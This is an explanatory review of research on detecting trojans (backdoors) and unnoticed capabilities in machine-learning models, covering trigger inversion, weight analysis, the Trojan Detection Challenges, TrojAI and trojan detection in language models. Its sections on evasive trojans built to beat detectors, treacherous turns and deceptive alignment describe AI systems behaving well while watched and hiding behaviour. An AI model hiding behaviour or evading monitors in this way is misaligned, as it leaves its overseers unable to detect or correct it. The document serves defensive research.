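# Detecting hidden functionality in machine-learning models: the research agenda since 2021

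## What the 2021 roadmap asked for

Hidden functionality is behaviour or ability in a machine-learning model that its developers or users do not know about. Somebody may have planted it, or it may have arisen unintentionally in training. It is hard to detect because developers do not write a neural network as explicit instructions that they could, at least in principle, read back, as they can with ordinary software. The network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights, which a training algorithm adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Developers then test the network on further examples, but they learn little about how it handles inputs they never thought to try.

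In September 2021, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), by four researchers from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, listed detecting such behaviour among the priorities for the whole field. It sorted the technical work into four problems. Robustness means withstanding hazards such as freak events and attackers. Monitoring means noticing hazards. Alignment means giving systems objectives that match human values and getting them to pursue those objectives safely. Systemic safety concerns a system's surroundings, including the insecure software around it and the institutions that steer it. A footnote in the appendix illustrates the division by comparing monitoring to a wet floor sign, which doesn't dry the floor but reduces the number of people who walk across it.

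The roadmap divides monitoring into three parts. Anomaly detection flags inputs or events unlike those in the model's training data, so that an operator can step in. "Representative model outputs" covers calibration and honesty, which have their own literatures. Hidden functionality covers trojans, which someone plants in the model, and capabilities that nobody has noticed.

The choice of tasks depended partly on the intended readers. Dan Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, that the paper was for the whole machine-learning community. Hendrycks wanted more than a third of that community to work on safety. So the co-authors avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), left risks to human survival mostly implicit, and looked for problems that would interest researchers not already concerned about those risks. They also chose narrower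 problems that they thought more tractable and more neglected, including the detection of unexpected abilities, over a broad call for interpretability, the effort to understand what goes on inside a network.

### Trojans and unnoticed capabilities

A trojan, which many papers call a backdoor, is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input appears. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that controls entry to a building. The system normally admits only the people it should, but an adversary has planted a trojan that opens the door when the adversary wears a specific item of jewellery. The jewellery is the trigger, the input pattern that activates the trojan. Admission is the target, the output that the trojan produces. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target. If the adversary tries the door 100 times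 with the jewellery on and gets in 97 times, the rate is 97%.

Ordinary testing misses trojans because the test images don't carry the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the founding papers on trojans, considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if its accuracy on a private test set is high enough. The paper's trojaned sign reader mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they carried a particular sticker, yet it lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. The trojan also survived retraining. After a trojaned network was adapted from American to Swedish signs, its accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was in view.

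Trojans differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool a model. An attacker makes an adversarial example after training to exploit an accidental weakness in a network that may not have been tampered with. A trojan is already in the weights when the customer receives them.

Nobody deliberately plants unnoticed capabilities in a model. Early models gave little cause for worry, since a network trained on handwritten digits can do little except classify them, but large models can gain capabilities unexpectedly. Hendrycks and colleagues point to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which gained the ability to do arithmetic as its developers made it larger, though they had not explicitly trained it to. Other researchers had watched a network's performance on test data jump from chance to perfect while its training loss barely moved. Some abilities came to light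 only after release. Users of one published image-and-text model discovered that it helped to produce much better pictures if they added "generated by Unreal Engine", the name of a video-game graphics system, to the request.

The Unreal Engine effect shows fairly well why the two topics share a heading. Nobody planted it, but the phrase works much as a trojan's trigger does, bringing out a function that is in the weights but that normal use does not reveal. An inspector who receives a finished model faces a similar search in both cases. Detectors can be tested on trojans because whoever plants one knows that it is there and what sets it off. No one has that knowledge about a capability that nobody has noticed. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that work on trojans, where success is measurable, could provide a basis for detecting hidden functionality in general.

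Trojans and hidden capabilities have less in common than their shared heading suggests. A trojan in an image classifier usually has a compact trigger and a definite target, and an auditor can search for both. A capability may come out only after careful prompting or further training, so a failed search is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Hendrycks and colleagues raised this problem when they discussed removing dangerous abilities, warning that it may be hard to tell whether a capability is truly gone or only obscured or partly removed.

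Work on anomalies and trojans was under way before 2021. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that classifiers tend to give their top answer a lower probability on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still rated this simple signal "nontrivial to surpass". IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, opened its *TrojAI* programme to bids in May 2019. The programme aimed to detect trojans in completed AI systems before deployment, and its later stages put more weight on mitigating them, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). Scanning for unnoticed capabilities was further behind, and in 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues were still suggesting that large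 research groups begin it.

### The treacherous turn in miniature

The roadmap also hints at a second reason to study trojans. It says that some hidden abilities might resist monitoring, and it gives two examples. In an evolution experiment, digital organisms, which are simple self-copying programs, evolved to detect when the experimenter was testing them and to "play dead" until the test was over. Volkswagen built cars to get past emissions monitors. A capable AI agent might do something similar without any malice, simply because training rewarded it for winning human approval and deception was one way to win it.

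Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argued explicitly that trojans "provide a microcosm for studying treacherous turns". ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) In a treacherous turn, an AI system behaves well while its monitors could stop it, then irreversibly escapes human control once they have cleared it or it can overpower them. They start from the trojan literature, which had shown that a network can contain a hidden, dangerous mode of behaviour, put there by people who poisoned its training data or edited its weights. A misaligned AI or an outsider might likewise hide behaviour that emerges at a chosen moment, and a future system able to plan might have plans that its designers know nothing about. In each case, somebody has to find a conditional behaviour without knowing the condition. They imagined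 that the research, once mature, would include tools that reconstruct the triggering conditions from the network itself.

How much does the argument establish? It shows that networks have room for behaviour of this kind. It gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces it, and Hendrycks and Mazeika present the danger as speculative. There is also the matter of resemblance. Hendrycks and Woodside (2022), in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a companion piece for readers already worried about such risks, list several objections, without endorsing all of them:

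- Most planted trojans only flip a classifier's answer from one class to another, and real hidden behaviour could be far more complex.
- Real hidden behaviour might be hidden in a very different way from anything a human plants, in which case trojan detectors might not help.
- The whole exercise might be unnecessary, if bad intent turns out to be legible in an AI's train of thought or if large deceptions prove hard to keep up.

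In 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, stated the worry about resemblance more sharply. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers the possibility that a model reasons about its own training and performs well unless it sees clues that training is over. Such clues correspond to a trojan's trigger, and a model that would behave well with or without them corresponds to the unmodified original. The analogy treats the training process as the attacker, because ordinary training produces the deceptive model without any adversary.

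Planted trojans are probably harder to detect than a treacherous turn in one respect and easier in another. They are harder in that a human attacker may be trying specifically to defeat detectors, which ordinary training is not. They are easier in that a trigger such as a sticker on a stop sign is a fixed pattern that one can search for. The cue for a treacherous turn would depend on the model's own judgement about whether anyone is watching, and could vary each time. If a detector misses simple planted trojans, there is therefore little reason to expect it to catch anything subtler. Catching them is only a first test, because the detector could still miss subtler behaviour.

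What trojan research did have was a score. Hendrycks and Woodside remark that transparency research, their term for interpretability, had set itself the goal of finding functionality that another person had implanted, and had not met it. One of the criticisms they list is that the area had no metrics, whereas trojan detection did. (The same goal returned some years later in auditing games on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw.)

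### The proposals

Hendrycks and colleagues ended each part of the roadmap with directions for research. Five of them bear most directly on hidden functionality and anomalies:

1. Contests between attackers and auditors. New kinds of trojan keep appearing, and a detector that does well on a fixed collection may fail on the next one. The four authors wanted an "adaptive competition" in which researchers take both roles.
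2. Implanting known flaws to validate detectors. Researchers hide some functionality in a model on purpose and see whether a detection method finds it. If it does not, its silence about some other model means very little.
3. An evolving testbed for hazardous capabilities. The examples in the paper are executing malicious code that a user supplies, generating illegal or unethical content, and writing convincing but wrong text on arbitrary topics. The testbed would have to keep changing, and large research groups would use it to scan for numerous abilities that nobody had yet observed.
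4. Predicting a model's capabilities from its weights alone. This might reveal abilities that standard prompts do not bring out. It is easily the most ambitious item of the five, and the paper spends one sentence on it.
5. Anomaly detectors that catch most hazards and raise few false alarms. The comparison is with nuclear power plants and military aircraft carriers, whose operators stop responding to alarms if too many are false.

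The roadmap also made smaller suggestions. For trojans, it proposed research on removing a trojan from a model, reconstructing a clean dataset from a model, and detecting poisoned training data. It also asked for methods to deal with trojans written directly into the weights, since a defence that only inspects training data would miss them. For capabilities, it suggested extrapolating how abilities grow with scale and looking for odd failures that might be symptoms of something unintended. For anomalies, it asked for detectors that could help explain where an anomaly came from and whether it was a nuisance or a danger.

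An appendix rates every problem from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Hidden functionality and anomaly detection both got a three for importance and a two for neglectedness. For tractability, hidden functionality got a two, meaning that steady progress was likely, while anomaly detection got a three, meaning that there was "obvious low-hanging fruit" and that a large effort would bring large gains. Anomaly detection's tractability rating seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that detectors for large-scale images still could not reliably recognise random noise as anomalous.

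In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika gave anomaly detection a score of two, and Hendrycks and Woodside called detecting image anomalies one of the hardest problems in image understanding. Trojans, which by then had a separate row, stayed at two. Transparency got a one, the lowest possible score.

### Whole models, single inputs, and how to score a detector

The proposals mix two kinds of check, which ARC calls static and dynamic detection. Static detection means examining the whole model, here the face-recognition system, once before anyone installs it, to see whether it contains a trojan. Dynamic detection means checking each camera image while the system is running, to see whether that image is setting off a trojan. TrojAI set out to do static detection. Anomaly detectors normally do dynamic detection, though most look for any unfamiliar input rather than specifically for triggers.

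Static and dynamic checks are difficult in different ways. A static check has to cover inputs that nobody has seen, including any trigger. A dynamic check receives the trigger if there is one, but it must decide immediately for every visitor. A false alarm rate of one in a hundred would be tolerable for a one-off inspection, but at a door used by a thousand people a day it means about ten wrongful stops daily.

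Checks also differ in what the auditor may look at. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define black-box access as the ability to query a system and observe its outputs. White-box access also covers the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the network computes on a given input) and the gradients, which measure how the output would change if a weight or an input changed slightly. They note that recent audits of leading systems had relied mainly on black-box access. A testbed for hazardous capabilities can run with black-box access, but predicting capabilities from weights requires white-box access.

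A detector usually outputs a score, with higher scores more suspicious, and someone has to choose the threshold for raising an alarm. Accuracy is a poor way to compare detectors. If one network in a hundred has a trojan, a detector that calls every network clean is 99% accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which here means a trojaned network above a clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

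Suppose a detector scores six networks. The three with trojans get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three clean ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Matching every trojaned network with every clean one makes nine pairs. The trojaned networks at 0.9 and 0.7 outscore all three clean ones, and the one at 0.4 outscores two of them. The trojaned network scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%.

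Measuring the area under the curve directly gives the same figure. The curve plots the share of trojaned networks caught (vertical axis) against the share of clean networks wrongly flagged (horizontal axis) as the threshold is lowered from above the highest score. The detector first catches two of the three trojans, then flags the clean network at 0.6, then catches the last trojan at 0.4. Only clean networks score below that. The curve therefore has a height of 2/3 for the first third of the horizontal axis and 1 for the rest, so the area under it is 2/9 + 6/9 = 8/9.

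An AUROC of 89% counts as "good" on a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel offered in a footnote and called debatable, but it may not be good for someone who has to act on the alarms. Any threshold low enough to catch all three trojans in the example also flags a clean network, and false alarms are a bigger problem when trojans are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 networks are trojaned, and a detector catches 90% of the trojans while wrongly flagging 10% of the clean networks. It raises nine true alarms and 99 false ones, so only one alarm in twelve is real. AUROC doesn't account for such an imbalance between classes, so Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on the share of alarms that are real.

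## Contests to find trojans in collections of image networks

Measuring the AUROC of a trojan detector requires a large collection of networks, each labelled as containing a trojan or not. Contest organisers create these collections by training hundreds or thousands of small networks and planting a trojan in about half of them. They publish some of the networks with their labels, which contestants use to build a detector. The organisers then run the detector on other networks whose labels they have withheld. The detector may use ordinary images of the kind that the networks classify, but it does not receive any images containing the trigger.

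*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find trojans in a collection of 8,000 image networks, held at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) counts 19,264 networks that IARPA's TrojAI programme made for its rounds of testing from 2020 onwards. The two efforts give rather different impressions of how hard the problem is, mostly because the contestants had different things to work with.

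### Searching for a trigger

Trigger inversion needs no labelled networks. Its best-known version is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. In a network with a trojan, a small patch is enough to push any image into the target class, whereas pushing every image into one class of a clean network normally takes a much larger change. Neural Cleanse therefore finds, for each class, the smallest change that pushes every image into it, and then checks whether one class needs a much smaller change than the others.

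A candidate trigger has two parts. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of that pixel to replace. The pattern Δ holds the colours to put there. Stamping the trigger on an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

and for each class t the method looks for the m and Δ that minimise

(average of ℓ(t, f(x′)) over a set of clean images) + λ · |m|

Here f is the network, ℓ is a loss that is large when the network gives class t a low probability, and |m| is the sum of the mask's entries. The first term is lower for triggers that work, the second is lower for small triggers, and λ sets the balance between them. The search starts from an arbitrary mask and pattern. It repeatedly computes how the total would change if each entry changed slightly, then moves every entry a little in the direction that lowers the total. It also adjusts λ as it runs, so that the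 final trigger still makes the network assign nearly all the images to class t.

Suppose the network classifies handwritten digits, and the masks for digits 0 to 9 contain 62, 55, 70, 66, 58, 74, 61, 12, 68 and 64 pixels. The median is 63. The distances from the median are 1, 8, 7, 3, 5, 11, 2, 51, 5 and 1, and their median is 5. Multiplying by the standard factor of 1.4826, which makes this figure comparable to a standard deviation, gives about 7.4. The mask for digit 7 is 51 pixels below the median, or 6.9 times that figure. Neural Cleanse flags masks that are more than 2 times that figure below the median. The next furthest mask, for digit 5, is only 1.5 times that figure from the median, and it would not count anyway because it is larger than the median. The auditor concludes that the network has a trojan with target 7, and also has a rough reconstruction of the trigger.

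Searching fully for every class is slow. K-Arm, a scanner from a Purdue University team in TrojAI, works on one class at a time. It favours classes whose masks are small or shrinking fast, but chooses partly at random so that it can return to a class that looked unpromising. The true target does not always stand out early. In one TrojAI network, it had the smallest mask after the first round of optimisation, but in another its mask stayed larger than many others until the fifth. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, a scanner that looks for individual neurons able to switch the network's output.

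The method assumes that the trigger is small and always the same. This assumption fails for some of the TrojAI networks, where the organisers used a colour filter over the whole picture as the trigger.

### Learning from labelled networks

The alternative is to learn from examples what trojaned networks have in common. MNTD, which Xiaojun Xu and colleagues published in 2021, is a meta-network, a network that classifies other networks. It starts with networks labelled as trojaned or clean and some query images, which can begin as random noise. It runs the queries through each labelled network and joins the outputs, from which a small classifier predicts whether the network has a trojan. Training adjusts both the classifier and the pixels of the queries, so that the queries become images on which trojaned and clean networks give different outputs. To check a new network, an auditor runs the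 finished queries through it and reads the classifier's score.

Weight analysis examines a model's weights without querying the model. A TrojAI team from the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley computed simple statistics for the weights in each layer, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, along with more elaborate ones describing the structure of the weight matrices. It then trained an off-the-shelf classifier on these statistics.

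A team at UC San Diego offers an explanation for why trojans that send every class to one target show up in simple weight statistics. The last layer of a classifier has a row of weights for each class, which multiply the features extracted by earlier layers. When the trigger is present, the target class must get the highest score whatever else is in the picture, so training builds up positive weights in its row. The team adds up the weights in each row and applies a statistical test for a single outlier. The test works on one suspect network, although labelled networks help to set the threshold.

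Weights are hard to compare across networks that started training from different random weights. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, leaves a network's function unchanged, so weights in the same position in two networks needn't correspond. One TrojAI team dealt with this by sorting the weights in each layer by size, which discards their positions. On networks from the 2022 challenge, sorting raised the AUROC of a linear classifier from 54% to 87% for digit networks and from 44% to 90% for traffic-sign networks. TrojAI's image networks typically started from shared pretrained weights, so the positions did correspond. Sorting made detection worse on those networks, and for one architecture the AUROC fell from 100% to 80%.

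### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2022

The challenge drew 193 teams, 70 of which made a total of 1,210 submissions. The networks classified handwritten digits, two sets of small photographs, or German traffic signs. In the detection track, half of the trojans had a patch of random pixels as their trigger, and half had a random pattern blended over the whole image. The organisers had trained these trojans to be harder to detect than standard ones.

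There were five tracks. In the detection track, contestants had to say which networks had trojans. This track used 3,000 networks, a third of them for training. Two further tracks used 2,000 networks each, all known to have trojans. Contestants had to name the trojan's target class in one and mark the trigger's location and shape in the other. In the evasive trojans track, contestants planted trojans in 200 digit networks, and the organisers then ran existing detectors on these networks. Each trojan needed an attack success rate above 97%. The final round was another detection task, on 1,000 digit networks, half of which had trojans made with one of the top three methods from the evasive track.

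| Track | Measure (%) | Top three entries | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC | 99.98, 99.96, 99.5 | Neural Cleanse 73.7, MNTD 63.4, ABS 62.9 |
| Target class | Accuracy | 98.6, 96.2, 95.5 | Neural Cleanse 55.7, ABS 41.6, MNTD 28.6 |
| Trigger location | Overlap | 28.4, 28.1, 11.1 | Neural Cleanse 6.6, MNTD 5.5 |
| Evasive trojans | Highest detector AUROC (lower is better) | 49.3, 52.6, 54.2 | Organisers' evasive trojans 73.9, standard trojans 94.1 |
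| Final round | AUROC | 100.00, 100.00, 99.7 | Neural Cleanse 60.3, MNTD 49.8, ABS 49.0 |

A team called Exness won the detection track with a very simple weight analysis. The team computed summary statistics for each layer and trained simple regression models on them, which worked well on the digit and photograph networks. Most winning teams used different methods for different kinds of network, and several used trigger inversion for part of the work.

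Locating the trigger was much harder. The overlap score is the area shared by the predicted and true patches, divided by the total area they cover. Two patches of equal size score 28.4% if they share about 44% of their area, since 0.44 / (2 − 0.44) ≈ 0.28. The winning method's predictions overlapped the true patch most of the time, whereas MNTD's usually missed it. So the best entries could detect trojans and identify their target classes almost perfectly, but could locate the triggers only roughly. An auditor who has to convince a supplier that its model contains a trojan would want a more precise location.

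The scoring of the evasive track had a flaw. An entry's score was the highest AUROC that any of three detectors reached on its trojans, and contestants tried to make this as low as possible. But an AUROC far below 50% doesn't mean that a trojan is well hidden. A detector with an AUROC of 20% scores the trojaned network below the clean one in four pairs out of five, so reversing its scores gives an AUROC of 80%. The hardest trojans to detect are those that leave the AUROC at exactly 50%. Two of the three detectors were fixed in advance, and the metric gave contestants a reason to push their AUROCs below 50%. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that reversing these detectors' scores would have caught the submitted trojans at better than chance, but add that the winning entries still beat the organisers' own evasive trojans after allowing for this. The winning entries reduced the third detector,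 MNTD, to chance even though it was trained on the submitted trojans.

In the final round, new detectors achieved an AUROC of 100% on the same kind of trojan that MNTD and ABS had detected no better than chance. One of the two teams with perfect scores had applied a time-series classifier directly to the networks' weights. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a trojan's ability to evade existing detectors is little assurance that it will evade new ones. They also suggested that it may be hard to plant a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights.

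### TrojAI's rounds

TrojAI was designed for an organisation that buys a finished network from somebody else and wants software to check it for trojans. Four research teams, whose members included several universities, worked under contract, and outsiders could also enter the contests. The programme started with image classifiers and went on to object detectors, text classifiers, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, towards the end, large language models.

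The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, ran the tests. For each round it published a training set of networks and kept a test set and a holdout set hidden. Contestants submitted their software, which NIST ran offline on its own machines, and the scores appeared on a public leaderboard. This prevented contestants from inspecting the hidden networks themselves, which would have defeated the purpose of building an automatic tool. However, a team could submit roughly every 12 hours, so it could tune its detector to the test set by trial and error. The holdout set was meant to reveal such tuning.

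NIST also made the trojans more varied than in most academic work. A network could have up to four. Some triggers worked only on images of one class, in one part of the picture, or in one colour. In later rounds the training sets shrank, sometimes to one clean network and one trojaned one.

The table gives the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues report for trigger inversion and for weight analysis in several rounds. The two columns come from separate chapters and different teams, so small differences between them mean little.

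| Round | Trigger inversion (%) | Weight analysis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 91 | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 91 | – |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 92 | – |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 93 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 96 | 96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 86 | 99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 93 | 75 |
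| Android malware, November 2023 | 99 | 99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 71 | 72 |

The 2022 object-detection round used two architectures and a single dataset, and many methods did well. Seventy detectors from ten teams met the standard that NIST set for its later analysis, which included an AUROC of at least 85%, and they averaged 91%. The 2023 round mixed datasets and architectures. Only the Purdue team's detectors met the standard, averaging about 90%, while the next two teams' best detectors averaged 76% and 72%. The winning method was a form of trigger inversion. Weight analysis seems to work best when the networks closely resemble each other.

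Weight analysis takes very little compute. One pipeline got through a whole round of malware detectors in about ten minutes. Trigger inversion can take much longer. Object detectors have so many possible combinations of class and location that existing trigger-inversion scanners took 50 hours on average to check one network, when the limit was ten minutes. The Purdue team redesigned the search to cut this to a few hundred seconds. The final report calls trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the networks grew. In one experiment with a fixed dataset and trigger type, weight analysis became less accurate as networks got larger, probably because a trojan can be spread over many small changes in the weights. Trigger inversion also produces a candidate trigger that someone can test, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability.

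The final report lists AUROCs of 100% under trigger inversion for two of TrojAI's four rounds on game-playing agents, both from 2023, but the method used doesn't reconstruct a trigger. It measures how sensitive an agent's decisions are to each part of what it observes, and a classifier then learns to recognise trojaned agents from the pattern of these sensitivities.

### Scores that did not carry over

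To test how much the detectors depended on the round they were built for, NIST ran entries from each of the three image-classification rounds between August 2020 and February 2021 on networks from the other two. One team's December 2020 detectors did well in their own round but poorly in the others. The Purdue group did better, with some of its December entries working on the August networks and some of its February entries working on August's and, to a degree, December's. But none of its December entries worked well on the later February networks. Most of the detectors that worked across several rounds were built by people who had already seen those rounds.

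This test used cross-entropy as its score rather than AUROC. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. NIST's target in the early rounds was 0.345. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A detector that gives a clean network a 99% chance of having a trojan adds 4.6 to the sum before averaging, compared with 2.3 if it gives a 90% chance. Contestants soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and the programme later switched to AUROC.

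Some detectors also overfit to the training networks within a round. In February 2021, three of the Purdue group's early entries did very well on the training networks but poorly on the hidden ones. The group's next entry did worse on the training networks but better on the hidden ones, and was the one that met the target. NIST found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions, since scores on the holdout set were about as good.

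In some rounds, combining detectors gave worse results than using the best single detector. For the August 2020 networks, one weighted combination scored 0.267 on the test set but 0.716, worse than guessing, on the holdout set. The best single detector scored 0.383 there. Over the first nine rounds, the scores of the two kinds of combination NIST tried changed by 51% and 60% on average between the test and holdout sets, compared with 14% for the best single detectors.

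It is also unclear which networks are hard to classify. Detectors made more mistakes on networks with low accuracy in the February 2021 round, but on networks with high accuracy in September 2022. Neither pattern is very secure, since NIST had about 300 networks to analyse from the February 2021 round, out of some 900 million possible combinations of settings. NIST warns on its *Results* page that leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset used and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

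Moving to another domain was harder still. A method that looked at weight gradients (how the loss changes with each weight) had AUROCs of 90% for image classifiers and 91% for detectors of malicious PDF files, but 51% for the 2023 object detectors. Reese and colleagues say the teams could often keep the same broad technique but had to do a lot of work for each new domain. They report one fairly modest exception, in which the sensitivity method for game-playing agents was moved from a fixed maze-like environment to a randomised version without any tuning and still had an AUROC of 98%.

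### Triggers that nobody planted

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, and many occurred at least partly because clean networks can have triggers too. Networks learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and a strong enough shortcut can work like a planted trigger. The programme called such shortcuts natural trojans.

They can occur in the earlier example with ten digits. Suppose the network is clean, but a fairly small mark happens to make it read most digits as a 7, so the mask for 7 is 40 pixels instead of 12. The median and the typical distance stay the same. The mask for 7 is 23 pixels below the median, which gives a score of 3.1, so Neural Cleanse still raises an alarm.

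The Purdue team's answer was a filter called Ex-Ray. Suppose a scanner has found a trigger that turns class A into class B. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between images of A and B, also swap the classifications. These neurons represent the ordinary difference between the classes. Ex-Ray then compares images of A with and without the trigger in the same way. If the two sets of neurons largely coincide, the trigger reproduces a real difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. For instance, if two people differ only in their noses, a patch that puts one person's nose on the other is a natural trigger. The filter improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25% and ABS's by 17–41%.

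Whether to filter out natural trojans depends on what the auditor is looking for. An auditor who suspects sabotage wants to discard them. But they are still hidden functionality, since the developers don't know about them and an attacker who discovers one could use it without having touched the model. A detector that flags one has found an exploitable weakness but misidentified its origin.

One of TrojAI's test teams looked for such weaknesses directly by comparing a clean classifier's errors under different conditions. For images of military facilities, its performance was significantly different between 8 and 9 a.m. than at other times, with a z-score of −14.3 (the difference measured in standard deviations of chance variation). The team had picked the most extreme of many time windows, which inflates the z-score, but that alone is very unlikely to produce one this large. It described the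 analysis as exploratory. The obvious next step is to check whether trojan detectors raise more false alarms on networks with more of these weaknesses, which the team left for later work.

### What the labels were worth

In the 2022 challenge, new detectors caught trojans that had been designed to beat the old ones, which gave the organisers real grounds for optimism. But the defenders had the advantage of going last. Contestants in the evasive track had to beat three particular detectors, and the teams in the final round could then design new detectors for one known way of planting trojans. An attacker who could respond to the new detectors might do better, and some theoretical results suggest that certain trojans can be made undetectable.

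The larger problem is that the detection track supplied 1,000 labelled networks for training, made in the same way as the test networks. A real auditor usually has one suspect network, no related trojaned networks, and no idea how an attacker would have inserted a trojan. Neural Cleanse, which doesn't learn from labelled networks, had an AUROC of 73.7% in the detection track and 60.3% in the final round. These figures are probably closer to what such an auditor could have expected at the time than 99.98% or 100%. Labels don't explain the whole gap, because MNTD also had them and did worse than Neural Cleanse. Some of the improvement came from better methods.

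TrojAI's results fit this interpretation. Its detectors often had AUROCs above 90% on networks made the same way as those they were trained on, and lost much of their accuracy on other networks. Known types of trojan therefore seem to have features that a classifier can learn, but neither contest found a feature that all trojans share.

Auditors could perhaps make their own labelled collection of small networks. Reese and colleagues estimate that training a TrojAI image classifier takes five to ten hours on a high-end graphics processor, so training 1,000 would take 5,000 to 10,000 hours. Fewer may be enough. In one TrojAI team's experiment on very small networks that classified pictures of clothing, 20 labelled networks were enough for an AUROC above 95%, and the AUROC reached 99% even when the trojans in training had a checkerboard trigger and those in the test had a watermark. A checkerboard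 and a watermark are fairly similar triggers, though, and auditors would still have to guess the general kind of trojan correctly.

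## Tests of trojan detection in language models

Trigger inversion suits image classifiers because the search can try every class as the target and adjust each pixel of a candidate trigger slightly. A language model can produce any text, so the search can't try every target. The model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens can't be adjusted slightly, so the search has to swap one for another and check whether the result improves. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 4 × 10⁶⁷ possible triggers of 15 tokens.

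The lack of in-between tokens turned out to be manageable. From March 2021 to January 2022, TrojAI ran five rounds on text networks with narrow jobs, such as judging the sentiment of a passage or picking out names. Reese and colleagues list AUROCs of 92–95% for the best trigger inversion in each. The Purdue University team let each position in a candidate trigger hold a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The search gives every token i a score zᵢ and turns the scores into weights:

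weight of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / (sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all tokens j)

T is the temperature. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 73% and 27% at T = 1. At T = 0.1, the first token has more than 99.9%, so the mixture is practically a single token. A search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck, so the team starts high and lowers T gradually.

Models that generate free text are harder to check for trojans for two further reasons. The auditor usually doesn't know what output to look for, and many strings that nobody planted can produce the same output as a planted trigger.

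### A thousand trojans in one model

The second Trojan Detection Challenge showed how common such unplanted strings are. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) gives its dates as 26 July to 7 November 2023 and lists a $30,000 reward for the detection track on the larger of two models. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the task and analyses the results for the smaller model, which had 1.4 billion parameters.

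The organisers planted 1,000 trojans in each model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Contestants received the weights, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of them as examples. They had to work out the triggers for the other 80. They already knew that the model had trojans and what the trojans produced, so the contest tested only whether they could reconstruct triggers.

Two metrics counted equally towards the ranking. The first, recall, measured how closely the submitted strings resembled the planted triggers. The scorer found the best match for each planted trigger among the strings submitted for its target, then averaged the scores of these matches. The second metric measured how well the submitted strings made the model produce the target text, by comparing the model's continuation of each string with that text.

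Both comparisons use BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts shared runs of one to four words. Suppose the planted trigger is "the quiet river runs past the old mill" and a contestant submits "the old river runs past the quiet barn". Seven of the eight submitted words also occur in the trigger, as do five of the seven pairs, two of the six triples and one of the five runs of four. BLEU is the fourth root of 7/8 × 5/7 × 2/6 × 1/5, or about 45%. (It also penalises submissions that are shorter than the trigger, which doesn't apply here.)

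| Method | Recall (%) | Forcing the target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences similar to the example triggers | 14–17 | – |
| Three baseline searches | 10.5–13.1 | 3.0–5.6 |
| ARCA | 7.7 | 35.8 |
| GCG, standard version | 10.9 | 6.8 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 16.7 | 98.7 |

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, tries a random selection of them and keeps the best. ARCA is a related search. Most contestants scored close to 100% on making the model produce the target, and simple evolutionary searches that used only the model's outputs could do it too. The best entries scored only about 16–17% on recall, which measures how closely their strings matched the planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues consider this no better than random sentences. In a doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026)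 puts the random baseline at about 14%, which would leave the winner slightly ahead.

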